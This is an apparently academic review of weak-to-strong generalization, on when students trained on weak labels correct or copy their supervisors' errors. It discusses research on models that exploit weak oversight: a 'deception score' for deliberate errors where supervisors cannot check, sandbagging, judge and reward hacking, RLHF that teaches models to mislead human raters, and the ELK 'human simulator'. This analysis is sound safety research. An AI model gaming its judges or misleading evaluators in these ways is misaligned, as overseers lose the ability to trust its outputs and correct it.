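Researchers can learn more by retraining the student without the side objective, which should remove drift but leave honest error. Deliberate choice is harder to establish, because the weak pull just described also makes errors cluster where the supervisor cannot check, as does a supervisor that removes every mistake it can see. Even in a study where researchers had trained a model to underperform on purpose, the tests did not distinguish honest failure from sabotage, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to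 stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*.

### The deception score

The original weak-to-strong experiment gave students no particular reason to exploit their supervisors. *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) gave its students one by training them toward conflicting goals. Most of its models are small by current standards. The first experiments used the GPT-2 and OPT families, and later ones added Mistral-7B and Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters.

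The target was harmlessness. Each item consists of a prompt and two replies, one of which people preferred as less harmful, and a model's confidence in that reply runs from 0 to 1. The team used 4,000 items to train the models on true labels, another 4,000 for weak labels and a final 4,000 for testing. It trained students under three conditions:

- With no conflict, the student learned only from the weak labels.
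- With an explicit conflict, it also received a reward toward harmfulness whenever it made a harmful prediction in training.
- With an implicit conflict, it also learned from 4,000 human-labeled comparisons of helpfulness, a goal that can pull against harmlessness.

Yang and colleagues then looked at the test items that a student got right without the conflict and wrong with it. They count a model as knowing an item if, after training on true labels, its confidence in the right reply is at least 0.75. The deception score is the share of the newly wrong items that the strong model knows and the weak model does not. If a student has 200 newly wrong items, and 80 of them are known only to the strong model, the score is 0.4.

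In the reward-modeling experiments, all the scores were around or above 0.2, and some exceeded 0.5, especially when the smallest GPT-2 was the supervisor. Scores were higher for stronger students and lower for stronger supervisors. The pattern also appeared when the student was shown only which reply the weak model preferred, not its confidence. A stronger explicit conflict raised the scores. Each result comes from a single training run because of the cost.

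Yang and colleagues also tried two remedies. In the first, the weak model trained an intermediate model, which then trained Mistral-7B. This consistently lowered the scores, but a large part of the problem remained. In the second, they kept only the labels that the weak model had got right with high confidence, which did not help. They infer that strong models may have some deeper way of perceiving what their supervisors know. A simpler reading, based on the pull of the labels, is that filtering removes the weak labels on unknown items, leaving even less to oppose the helpfulness data there.

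### Unknown inputs and indistinguishable inputs

Items unknown to the weak model need not all lie in the same cell. They do in the three-bit task when the supervisor answers with the cell averages. Its confidence in the right answer is then 1 when g = 0 and 1/2 when g = 1, so the unknown inputs are exactly those in the hard cell.

The 0.75 threshold can mark some answers in a cell as known and others as unknown even though no function in F can tell the two groups apart. Suppose 90% of the answers in a cell are 1 and the supervisor gives 0.9 throughout. Its confidence in the right answer is 0.9 where the truth is 1 and 0.1 where the truth is 0, so the threshold marks the first group as known and the second as unknown. This split depends on the true answers, which the supervisor doesn't have.

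Low confidence can also come from poor training. The weak models learned from only 4,000 examples, and a better-trained model of the same size might have recognized many of the items they did not know, which would make those items avoidable mistakes. The threshold also does not distinguish a model that is unsure from one that is confidently wrong, since both have less than 0.75 confidence in the right reply. Yang and colleagues found the same trend with thresholds of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85, so it is not specific to 0.75, but all of these thresholds relate to the cells in the same way.

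### What the score supports

Yang and colleagues treat any positive score as a sign of deception, because they expected items that only the strong model can answer to be the last ones the student gets wrong under a conflict. However, if the conflict made the student lose right answers at random, and 20% of its right answers were on such items, the score would be about 0.2. A positive score needs to be compared with that baseline.

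They partly address this by showing that, with the largest GPT-2 as supervisor, the deception score grew faster than the share of items known only to the strong model, especially under explicit conflict. They conclude that the main cause is probably that stronger models tend to deceive more. That comparison makes purely random losses unlikely, but the losses could still be concentrated on answers in which the student had low confidence.

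One of the paper's examples fits the second account. On a question about ways to steal electricity, the weak model had a confidence of 0.43 in the harmless reply, and the strong model trained on true labels had 0.99. The student trained on weak labels without conflict had only 0.53, and adding the helpfulness data lowered this to 0.30. By the paper's definition the strong model knew the answer, but the student trained on weak labels was only slightly above 0.5, so a modest drop in confidence was enough to change its answer. This is a single case, so it shows only that the mechanism can occur.

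The explicit conflict is also likely to amplify the supervisor's mistakes. It rewards harmful predictions only on items where the student already leans toward the harmful reply, and wrong weak labels push the student in that direction. The helpfulness data avoid this problem. Conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness are also common in real training, as Yang and colleagues argue in defense of the design.

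Yang and colleagues also compared students trained on weak labels, without any conflict, against models trained on true labels. The weakly trained students made extra mistakes on items known only to the strong model, and more of them as the gap in ability widened. They call this possible spontaneous deception but concede that the cause may simply be that a growing share of these items have wrong weak labels. They therefore rely mainly on the conflict experiments, where the student without conflict serves as the reference and any effect of bad labels alone should cancel.

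None of these comparisons measures intent. The paper asks whether strong models "might deliberately make mistakes", but the score depends only on which answers changed and how confident three other models were. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) attributes the same phenomenon to strong models overfitting to noisy weak labels, which requires no intent. There is good evidence that conflicting training makes students lose some answers their supervisors could not have checked, which is drift in the terms above.

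*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026), a later study, removed the added conflict. It used Llama models, two datasets of human preferences and four combinations of training methods. The researchers counted how many of the strong model's errors were confident (less than 0.25 confidence in the right reply) while the weak model was unsure (confidence between 0.25 and 0.75). The weak model's range excludes confidently wrong supervisors, so it is closer to a balanced cell than the earlier threshold.

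The share ranged from 0.002 to 0.457 across the eight settings. It was highest when reinforcement learning was used for both models, but the same combination scored 0.073 on the other dataset. The share rose with the spread of the strong model's confidence, though Osooli and colleagues call this correlation exploratory because it rests on eight points. Part of the correlation may be arithmetic, since a model with more extreme confidences has more chances to be confidently wrong. The measure also leaves out the student's confident corrections when its supervisor is unsure, so it cannot show whether departures in those cases help or hurt overall.

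### Training against a weak judge

Reinforcement learning is closer to the constrained objective described above. The student writes its own answers and earns a reward when a judge accepts them, so an answer's truth affects the reward only where the judge can detect it.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school math, using the model's own verdicts as the reward and no answer key. The format left little room for written reasoning, which kept accuracy low. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two smaller models on the same set of problems, in twelve pairings with eight judges. Both studies included a control in which the reward came from the true answers.

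| Student and judge | Answers the judge accepts | True accuracy | Accuracy gain with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou: 4B student, judging itself | 72% → 94% | 21% → 20% | 3 points |
| Wang: 0.5B student, 3B judge | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 2 points, within error |
| Wang: 1.5B student, 7B judge | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% | 5 points |

In Wang's twelve pairings, average accuracy never rose more than 4 points above its starting level, while acceptance rose in all eleven where Wang recorded it. The controls use true rewards to test whether the training recipe can raise accuracy at all. Wang's smaller student made no detectable gain even with true rewards, so the recipe may explain its flat accuracy. For Wang's larger student and for Zhou's, the flat accuracy is due to the judge.

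Zhou derives a limit on the gap between acceptance and accuracy. If A is the accuracy, the gap equals

(1 − A) · (share of wrong answers accepted) − A · (share of right answers rejected),

which is at most 1 − A. Zhou's model came close to the limit, with a gap of 0.735 where the limit was 0.79. When a model of the same size reasoned step by step, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap only 0.086. As with the bound on cells, a student has less to exploit where there is less room for error.

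Exploitation did not require a student stronger than its judge in either experiment. Zhou's student judged itself, and eleven of Wang's pairings used a judge at least as large as the student. Wang also tested whether the gap in ability between judge and student determines how quickly exploitation occurs. In two comparisons planned in advance, the judge with the larger advantage over its student was exploited sooner, which is the opposite of what that account predicts. Exploitation eventually tended to go deeper when the judge was worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones (correlation −0.69). Twelve pairings are too few to rule out an effect of the gap. Still, the result is consistent with the theory of cells, in which the supervisor class and the truth limit how much a student can exploit the supervisor, and the student's ability determines how close it gets to that limit.

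*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that grader quality had a similar effect outside mathematics. On medical questions, a student trained against a weak grader improved on an independent benchmark for 200 steps, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A student trained against a strong grader was still improving at the end of training.

A judge can be fooled by errors it has the capacity to detect. Zhou found that one model accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to work out the solution while judging, but only about 1% when it had to commit to its own answer first. A judge of that size could therefore detect most of these errors, and the student was exploiting the judge's failure to run the necessary tests.

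There is also evidence that students cannot exploit everything a judge misses. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) did 814 training runs in which models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered factual questions or abstained. A judge accepted its own student's wrong answers more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on the training questions but only 3 points on new ones. They also built a grader that accepted 35% of possible wrong answers by a rule with no learnable pattern. After training, it accepted 83–85% of its student's wrong answers to the training questions but only 35–36% on new questions, the rate expected by chance, because the students had memorized individual answers. To exploit a judge on new inputs, a student needs a pattern that it can learn and the judge cannot detect. A judge's uncertainty about a whole category of questions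 did carry over to new questions, since a student can recognize the category.

### Human judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence from experiments with people. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on a reward that imitates human ratings. The team applied it to models that answered questions about long stories or wrote short programs, then asked people to check the results within 3 to 10 minutes. Approval rose by 6 to 9 percentage points on the questions and 14 on the programs, while correctness barely changed. On the questions, with a reward made for the task, people accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41% before RLHF.

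In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examine the code and dispute what this shows about ordinary training. The software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained, and the reward model saw no story at all. They repeated only one setting, using the full stories and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human study, and they still consider the underlying risk plausible.

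*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say that such shortening is common in training software. They withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. That is a reasonable model of a weak supervisor, since a judge without the story has few ways to tell right answers from wrong ones. But a student that cannot see the relevant passage cannot correct the supervisor's mistakes either. The original experiment therefore shows what happens when a student can learn only to persuade. The repeat suggests that a student with access to the passage may learn to answer correctly instead, at least when its reward model can check the answers.

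Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured the pressure directly, without any training. They gave one model different instructions and had about 400 people either discuss policy questions with it or get feedback on their writing. On a separate set of factual questions, the version told to put accuracy ahead of agreement kept to the truth 82% of the time when challenged, compared with 60% for the version without special instructions. People nevertheless rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying. Versions told to flatter did not score significantly higher than the one without special instructions, so people penalized disagreement more clearly than they rewarded flattery. A student trained on such ratings would have a side objective that pulls it away from the truth whenever the truth contradicts the user.

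## Which supervisor errors a student copies

In Yue and Vance's trials, students could not exploit a grader on new questions when its mistakes followed no learnable pattern. Similarly, a student that fits its supervisor's labels can repeat a mistake on new inputs only if it has learned, in effect, where the supervisor goes wrong. The optimistic case therefore requires the supervisor's errors to look like noise to the student, because the student may learn any pattern it finds in them along with the task.

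### The mirror condition

For a linear student class S, a short deduction makes this exact. It starts from the projection property derived earlier, that a student s trained on unlimited weak labels has E[f · (w − s)] = 0 for every f in S. The same student trained on unlimited true labels, s₀, has E[f · (y − s₀)] = 0. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

E[f · (s − s₀)] = E[f · (w − y)], for every f in S.

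Now suppose that the supervisor's error has an average product of zero with everything in the student class:

E[f(x) · (w(x) − y(x))] = 0, for every f in S.

The difference s − s₀ belongs to S, so we can use it as f. This gives E[(s − s₀)²] = 0, so weak labels and true labels produce the same student. If the condition holds only approximately, with average products of at most ε for every f whose average square is at most 1, the two students differ by at most ε in root mean square.

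The condition is multiaccuracy for the student class S instead of the supervisor class F, so we can call it the mirror condition. When it holds, the student cannot learn the supervisor's errors. It neither implies nor follows from multiaccuracy for F, which means that the supervisor's tests cannot detect those errors.

In the three-bit task, a supervisor that answers with the cell averages misses only the XOR pattern, which no function in F can detect. A student limited to weighted sums of single bits cannot represent that pattern either, so the mirror condition holds. It learns the cell averages from true or weak labels, so it does as well as it can but no better than its supervisor. If the student's features also include the XOR pattern, it would make no mistakes when trained on true labels. When trained on weak labels, it still learns the cell averages, because it can now represent the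 pattern and so copies its absence from the labels.

If the student's class is linear and contains both the truth and the supervisor's answers, it also contains their difference, so the student copies the supervisor's error in full. Any improvement over the supervisor must then come from something this argument leaves out, such as limited data, limited training time or a penalty on large weights.

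Random mistakes in yes-or-no labels break the mirror condition, because the error always points away from the truth. If each true label y flips with probability e, the average label on an input is (1 − 2e) · y + e. With e = 0.3, a student that can represent the truth learns to output 0.7 where the truth is 1 and 0.3 where it is 0. These probabilities are too close to 0.5, but rounding them always gives the true label.

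### Equally accurate labels, different mistakes

Burns and colleagues tested the difference between noise and pattern directly. They took the internal features that a mid-sized model computes for SciQ, a set of science questions, and trained linear classifiers on them. A supervisor could use only the first k features, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce any supervisor exactly. The supervisors learned from 10,000 questions and labeled another 13,000 for the student. The team compared three kinds of weak label:

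| Weak labels | What the student learned |
|---|---|
| Answers from a supervisor with fewer features | Little improvement on the supervisor |
| True answers with random flips, at the same error rate | Accuracy well above that of its labels |
| Answers from a supervisor with 300 features, plus random flips | About the accuracy of that supervisor before the flips |

In the third result, one set of labels contained both kinds of error, and the student removed the random flips but kept the supervisor's own mistakes. We would expect this from the mirror condition, although the classifiers used logistic regression instead of squared error.

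The artificial labels with matched error rates extend the comparison to full fine-tuning. The team flipped labels on random questions, on the longest or shortest prompts, or on the questions where a strong model trained on true labels was least confident or most confidently correct. Students trained on randomly flipped labels often kept improving throughout training, while students trained on the real weak model's labels tended to improve at first and then pick up its mistakes. Students picked up the errors much sooner when the flips were on the longest prompts, presumably because length is easy to recognize.

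Burns and colleagues also added random noise to real weak labels, hoping to make them harder to imitate. Students imitated the labels less well, especially early in training, but were no more accurate in the end. Extra noise doesn't remove the pattern in the supervisor's errors, and it also makes the useful part of the labels harder to learn.

### How much students copied

Machine learning models usually overfit by training on the same examples many times. In the weak-to-strong experiments, students with much weaker supervisors began to lose accuracy before they had trained on every example once. They were overfitting to supervisor errors that recur across examples.

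The team estimated how much performance was lost by stopping training at the wrong time. To do this, they stopped when true accuracy peaked, which requires correct answers that a real supervisor would not have. On reward modeling, this raised the performance gap recovered by about 5 percentage points. On the language tasks, the figure was 15 points higher than at the end of training. It was also 10 points higher than when training stopped at the best agreement with held-out weak labels, so those labels were a poor guide to when to stop.

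Agreement between student and supervisor is another measure of copying. If the supervisor is right on 70% of inputs and the student agrees with it on 78%, the student must have repeated the supervisor's mistakes on at least 8% of all inputs. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, on every task and at every model size, so students must have copied some mistakes.

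Larger students agreed less with their supervisor, most clearly on the inputs it got wrong, even though they had more capacity to fit any labels and training was not stopped early. This suggests that a pretrained model has trouble fitting the errors of a smaller one, at least with limited data. Studies of knowledge distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, had reported similar difficulties.

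To discourage copying, the team then added a confidence term to the training loss, which rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions even where they contradict the weak labels. On the language tasks, this made the student agree less with the supervisor, mostly on the supervisor's mistakes. When the ability gap was large, it also reduced the advantage of stopping training at the best moment over choosing when to stop using weak labels, from about 15 points to 5. The added term slightly hurt smaller students.

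In a handful of the most successful cases, the student was right more often than it agreed with its supervisor. For yes-or-no questions, this means the student corrected more of the supervisor's mistakes than it repeated, since both figures include the inputs that student and supervisor both got right. However, the confidence loss does not use the correct answers. It strengthens whichever answer the student already favors, so these gains depended on the student favoring the right ones.

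### Which features carry the errors

With limited data, larger students need not copy more of the supervisor's errors, although the mirror condition seems to imply that they should because their classes contain more functions. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) help explain why in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They study linear models trained on fixed internal features and divide each model's features into a principal part, whose statistics a sample of the available size captures well, and a remainder that has little influence on new inputs.

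Their main result concerns the gap between a student trained on weak labels and the same student trained on true ones. The gap depends on the overlap between what the supervisor's principal features leave out and what the student's principal features cover. What the supervisor's features leave out corresponds to the limits of the supervisor class, and what the student's features cover corresponds to the student class. The XOR pattern in the three-bit task lies in the overlap whenever it is one of the student's principal features. With little regularization and well-behaved features, the student's squared error is roughly this gap plus the error it would have had with true labels.

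A supervisor's mistake outside the student's principal features does little harm, even if the student fits it perfectly. The student can use its remaining features to memorize individual wrong labels, which barely changes its answers to new questions. Xue and colleagues call this benign overfitting and object that theories based on a student's failure to fit its labels leave it out. Agreement with the supervisor on the training questions is therefore weak evidence of copying. Only agreement on new questions shows that the student has learned the supervisor's mistakes as a pattern.

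The overlap can be estimated without true labels. It closely tracked students' performance in experiments with 150 small transformers that predicted molecular properties and with 52 language models on five language tasks. It is useful for choosing models, but it only describes how much of an error would pass to the student and doesn't identify which answers are wrong.

*What Makes a Strong Model?* adds the supervisor's training to this account. For linear models trained by stochastic gradient descent, it splits the student's error into noise passed on by the supervisor, error from the student's own training, and a mismatch between the two models' features. The filtering described earlier acts on the noise from the supervisor.

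### Learning to predict the supervisor

A very capable student might represent its supervisor's mistakes better than any model in these experiments does. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes what could follow, using the example of an AI system that controls a vault holding a diamond. The system's predictor forecasts what a camera will show after a sequence of actions, and its reporter answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Some sequences of actions would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predictor's internal state would reflect this even though the video looks normal.

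People train the reporter on scenarios simple enough for them to judge, and two kinds of reporter would do well on these. The direct translator reads the predictor's internal state and reports the relevant facts in terms people understand. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. The two agree whenever people can tell what happened. If the diamond is gone but the video still shows it in place, the translator reports that it is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe.

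If the training labels contain any human mistakes, the simulator fits the labels better than the translator does. Suppose 100 of 10,000 labels are wrong in ways that follow from how people reason. An accurate translator contradicts all 100, while an accurate simulator contradicts none. In the terms used above, the simulator is the function that copies the supervisor.

Removing the mistakes from the training data eliminates this disadvantage, but the two reporters then have identical loss, so nothing in the data favors the translator. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume error-free labels for this reason. The three-bit task has the same problem. If we keep only the inputs with g = 0, every label is right, but a student that always answers 1 fits them as well as one that would compute XOR when g = 1.

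This also limits the case for filtering labels by confidence. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* uses Lang and colleagues' theory of neighboring inputs to argue that dropping low-confidence labels lowers the supervisor's error rate while keeping the mix of inputs similar. In the three-bit task, a supervisor that answers with the cell averages is unsure exactly when g = 1, so the filter would remove every hard input and completely change the mix. It would also keep confident mistakes, which are more dangerous for a student that learns patterns.

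Another option is to reward the translator for the extra information it uses, but a simulator can earn this reward too. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* consider a reward for reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state or are hard to predict. A simulator can use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities that a person would consider consistent with the video. Its answers then vary as much as the translator's, and simulating a person remains the simpler and faster method if it already was.

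Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case of a student copying its supervisor's errors. They added a sentence to every question that stated the weak model's answer, then asked the student for its own, so the student could copy the answer just by reading it. The average performance gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, with wide variation between tasks. The students' abilities and labels were the same as before, so making the supervisor's answer easy to find was enough to remove nearly all of the gain.

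The fall in copying among larger students is weak evidence about human supervisors, because a model trained on human writing may be able to predict people's answers much more easily than a small model's. As models improve, better features for the task could reduce copying, while better features for predicting people could increase it.

### When the student sees a different mix of inputs

The mirror condition averages over the student's training inputs, so an error can look like noise on one set of inputs and cause problems on another. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies this in a setting where irrelevant features accompany the right answer. For example, cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier may rely on the background. Animals on unusual backgrounds form a minority group.

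Let q₁ be the minority's share of the labeled data that trained the supervisor, and q₂ its share of the inputs that the supervisor labels for the student. In their linear model, both supervisor and student have the features they need for the task, but the supervisor mixes them with p features of the background. Take a student whose background features have nothing in common with the supervisor's, and test on equal numbers from both groups. With unlimited weak labels, the student's gain is then proportional to

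p + m · [(1/2 − q₁)² − (q₂ − q₁)²],

where m measures how far apart the two groups are in the supervisor's background features.

The first term is noise in the supervisor's use of the background, which the student filters out. The second can be read as the supervisor's error averaged over the backgrounds in the student's inputs, which the student copies because it cannot represent how that error changes with the background. This average is smallest when the student's inputs have the same mix of backgrounds as the supervisor's training data.

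If q₁ and q₂ are equal, the second term cannot be negative and the student always gains. But with q₁ = 0.4 and q₂ = 0.1, the bracket is 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08. Once m exceeds 12.5p, the student does worse than its supervisor however many weak labels it receives, because more labels only make its estimate of the wrong average more precise.

Liu and colleagues checked the pattern on four image datasets with supervisors and students drawn from five pretrained vision models, training only the final classification layer. When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, a larger minority share in the student's data increased the gain. When the supervisor had learned from the original, heavily skewed data, students gained on all four datasets if their inputs were equally skewed, and gained less as the inputs became more balanced. Because the supervisor was the same throughout, the smaller gain meant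 that balancing the student's data had made the student less accurate.

One proposed remedy does not require knowing which inputs belong to the minority. After the usual training, the student is retrained on the inputs where it is most confident, with a loss that penalizes it less for confidently contradicting a label. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of models and data, with average relative improvements of 4% to 12% depending on the dataset. For supervisors trained on skewed data, part of the benefit seems to come from dropping minority inputs, which brings the mix of groups in the student's data closer to that in the supervisor's. To that extent, the method works by avoiding inputs on which the supervisor is unreliable, and those may be the inputs where people most need the student to be right.

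### Similar models and the choice of supervisor

A simpler way to predict what a student will copy is to check whether it already makes the same mistakes as its supervisor. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measure the similarity of two models by how much they agree beyond what would be expected of independent models with the same accuracies. A score of 0 means they agree only as much as expected, and 1 is the maximum.

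One study paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each of the 12 pairs on 15 language tasks with a confidence loss. Similarity between supervisor and student before training had a correlation of −0.85 with how much the student's accuracy improved. Much of this correlation arises because a student has more to learn from a supervisor that is further ahead of it on the task. After controlling for the difference in accuracy, the correlation was −0.35, which is still statistically clear but means that similarity accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation.

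The same runs show where the students' answers came from. Goel and colleagues compared each student with a copy trained on true labels and sorted the test questions by which of the two teachers' methods worked:

| Test questions | Accuracy of the student trained on weak labels |
|---|---|
| Supervisor wrong, copy trained on true labels right | 71.9% |
| Supervisor right, copy trained on true labels wrong | 42.2% |

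The tasks have two possible answers, so every error the students made on the first group repeated a supervisor's mistake. This happened about 28% of the time, although the students could have learned the right answers. On the second group, copying the supervisor helped the student. Goel and colleagues attribute the 42.2% to knowledge that only the supervisor had. Some of it may be luck, because a second copy trained on true labels would also get some of those questions right. A comparison with such a copy would show how much is luck.

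These results favor models that differ, while those of Xue and colleagues favor a small overlap, but the two are compatible. A student with exactly its supervisor's features has nothing in the overlap and reaches its ceiling, but that ceiling is no higher than the supervisor's. The useful differences let a student drop its supervisor's errors without losing the information in the labels. Such differences may become harder to find. Among 130 language models on a public leaderboard, Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

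When several supervisors are available, the mirror condition suggests choosing the one whose errors the student would filter out. Suppose supervisor A has a squared error of 0.04, all of it inside the student class, and supervisor B has 0.09, of which only 0.01 is inside. A is more accurate, but its student inherits four times as much error. *Accuracy Is Not Value* gives two cases where the supervisors have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. In its simulations, the rankings of supervisors by accuracy and by value to the student had a correlation of 0.70 when errors pointed equally in all directions, but only 0.34 when errors had more structure. It is still unknown how often real supervisors' errors have this kind of structure.

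Choosing among supervisors requires a modest number of true labels, because unlabeled data alone is not enough. Combining m supervisors means estimating at most m − 1 unknown numbers, regardless of the student's size. For answers between 0 and 1, and with plenty of unlabeled inputs, the expected loss from choosing imperfectly is at most (m − 1)/n with n true labels. With five supervisors and 400 labels, it is at most 0.01. This guarantee covers linear students, and the loss is measured against the best combination of the available supervisors. If all the supervisors share a mistake that the student can represent, the student will copy it under any combination.

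### Whether human errors are noise or a pattern

Research on text annotation distinguishes random from systematic error, but it does not draw that distinction from the student's point of view. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), written for social scientists, lists ambiguity in texts as a source of random error, while *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) treats it as the source of systematic error. The second paper counts fatigue, lapses of attention and missing expertise as random.

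Whether a student copies a supervisor's error depends on whether the input predicts it. A lapse that could have happened on any question is noise. Errors from fatigue are partly predictable if people tire more on long documents, because the length is part of the input. Errors from missing expertise are predictable almost by definition, because people without it go wrong on particular kinds of question. The preference Naveed and Fain found for assistants that do not contradict the user also produces a pattern that a language model can easily recognize.

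Which errors a student copies also depends on its training data and ability. Random lapses average out over many labels, but shared misconceptions remain. A more capable student can also learn regularities that would be noise to a weaker one. Models should therefore learn more of the pattern in human errors as they become more capable and train on more data, although no experiment described here measures this with human labels.

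A human simulator, a student that learns to give the answer most people would give, could still appear to do well. Suppose people are wrong on 20% of questions. On 5% of the questions everyone shares the same misconception, and the other mistakes are independent lapses spread over the remaining 95%. The student is then wrong only on the 5%. If a model trained on true labels would make no mistakes, the student's performance gap recovered is 0.75, even though it corrects none of the shared misconceptions.

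Asking several people each question would reveal the lapses, because their answers would differ. But where people share a misconception, they would agree with one another and with the student.

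## What could tell correction from exploitation

As the flip argument showed, the supervisor's own tests can barely separate a correct student from its exact opposite on the hardest inputs. Telling the two apart takes something the supervisor lacks, which could be what the student learned in pretraining, a limited supply of true answers, or help running better tests.

### What pretraining makes prominent

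If students gain because pretraining gave them a good representation of the task, a model taken from early in pretraining should gain little. Yao, Wang and colleagues tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), using copies of two open language models saved at different stages of pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. Models of about 1 billion parameters supplied weak labels on the helpfulness or harmlessness of chatbot replies. The team trained a linear classifier on each copy's internal features.

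Students built on the earliest copies, such as roughly the first 15 copies of Pythia, failed to beat their supervisor. Students built on later copies did beat it, though their accuracy eventually leveled off and began to fluctuate. The best predictor of a student's accuracy was how easily a linear classifier could detect the concept from the copy's features. For Pythia on harmlessness, this explained about 90% of the variation in accuracy. Some of that is expected, because the students were themselves linear classifiers on those features.

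The paper's theory models pretraining as finding one direction. Inputs are random vectors that vary more along a direction v than along any other, and the true answer depends only on an input's component along a direction v*. Pretraining finds v without labels. A student that starts from a random direction has an overlap with v* of only about 1/√d in d dimensions, or 0.01 when d = 10,000. For the hard functions in the theory, such a student learns almost nothing even from true labels if the number of labels grows only in proportion to d. A student that starts close enough to v* moves toward it until the supervisor's bias stops it. The proof guarantees this only if the student starts within a certain angle of v*, which ranges from 0.6 to 6.1 degrees depending on the function, but in simulations it worked from as far away as about 50 degrees.

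Finding v does not determine its sign, so the student could start from v or −v. Yao and colleagues pick whichever fits the weak labels better. This choice needs only one bit from the labels, and a supervisor clearly better than chance will get it right given enough examples. That rules out a student that is wrong about the whole task. But the inverted student in the three-bit task is wrong only when g = 1, where the weak labels fit both students equally well, so the labels cannot determine which student is right.

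*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) assumes that pretraining has found less. In its setup, each task depends on one direction, and pretraining has only narrowed that direction down to a subspace of s dimensions. The strong model generates inputs that lie mostly in this subspace, and a weak model trained for the task scores them. Training the strong model on these scores turns some of its neurons toward the right direction. The number of scores required grows as s^(3/2), whatever the size of the full space. For s = 100, that is about 1,000 scores, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The procedure also preserves the strong model's features for other tasks, which standard fine-tuning can overwrite.

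The proof requires a weak model whose own neurons nearly match the true direction, and the weak model's errors limit how close a match it guarantees for the student. The proof explains how weak labels can select one of many things a student knows, but it does not show that the student will be right in cases its supervisor could not get right.

Both theories also assume that the prominent feature is the right one. Burns and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning makes concepts from pretraining more salient, and a short deduction shows how this can favor a false concept. Let y be the true answer and z some other property that impresses the supervisor, each equally likely to be +1 or −1 and independent of the other. The supervisor answers y with probability 0.6 and z with probability 0.4, so it is right 80% of the time. Suppose z is so prominent in the student's features that gradient descent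 learns it four times as fast as y. After training for a time t, the student's output is

0.6(1 − e^(−t)) · y + 0.4(1 − e^(−4t)) · z.

At t = 0.5 the student's output is about 0.24y + 0.35z. It has the sign of z whenever y and z differ, so it is right only half the time, even though the labels agree with y more often. At the end of training the output is 0.6y + 0.4z, which always has the right sign. Stopping early helps when the truth is the prominent feature and hurts when it isn't. Nobody could tell which case applies from the inputs and weak labels alone, because swapping the names of y and z changes nothing in the student's features or the labels except which of the two the supervisor favors.

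The pretraining experiments do not settle which case is more common. The helpfulness data record which reply people preferred, so a high score shows that pretraining makes human preferences easy to elicit. A feature for "good reply" and a feature for "reply that people like" would score about equally well.

### How many true outcomes it takes

True answers can decide between such features, and the theory of cells suggests where to spend them. In full, the theorem that Alur and colleagues proved about adjusting an expert's answers runs as follows. Take a cell on which every function in F has a covariance with the truth of at most α in absolute value. Let p be the expert's answer, between 0 and 1, and let γ + βp be the linear function of it that best predicts the truth on that cell. Then

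E[(y − γ − βp)²] + 4Cov(p, y)² ≤ E[(y − f)²] + 2α, for every f in F.

The proof first fits a line to the expert's answers, which lowers the squared error from Var(y) to Var(y) − Cov(p, y)²/Var(p). Since p lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4, so the reduction is at least 4Cov(p, y)². The proof then applies the earlier bound that no function in F can improve on the cell's average by more than 2α.

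In the X-ray experiment, the theorem guarantees the first radiologist a reduction of about 0.012 on the cell that the classifiers could not split, which held nearly 30% of the patients. Over all 500 patients, the radiologists and the classifiers were about equally accurate. The "truth" was the majority vote of five other radiologists, so part of the covariance may come from habits that radiologists share.

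The theorem holds for any source of answers, so we can treat the strong student as the expert and F as the supervisor class. On the hard cell of the three-bit task, the covariance with the truth is 1/4 for the correct student and −1/4 for the inverted student. For both, 4Cov² is 1/4, which is the whole variance of the truth on that cell. The best linear prediction of the truth from the student's answer s is s for the correct student and 1 − s for the inverted one. The inverted student, though always wrong on this cell, is therefore as useful as the correct one to a supervisor that knows the sign of the covariance.

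The supervisor doesn't know the sign of the covariance. The guarantee contains only its square, and computing β requires the covariance itself, which depends on the true answers in that cell.

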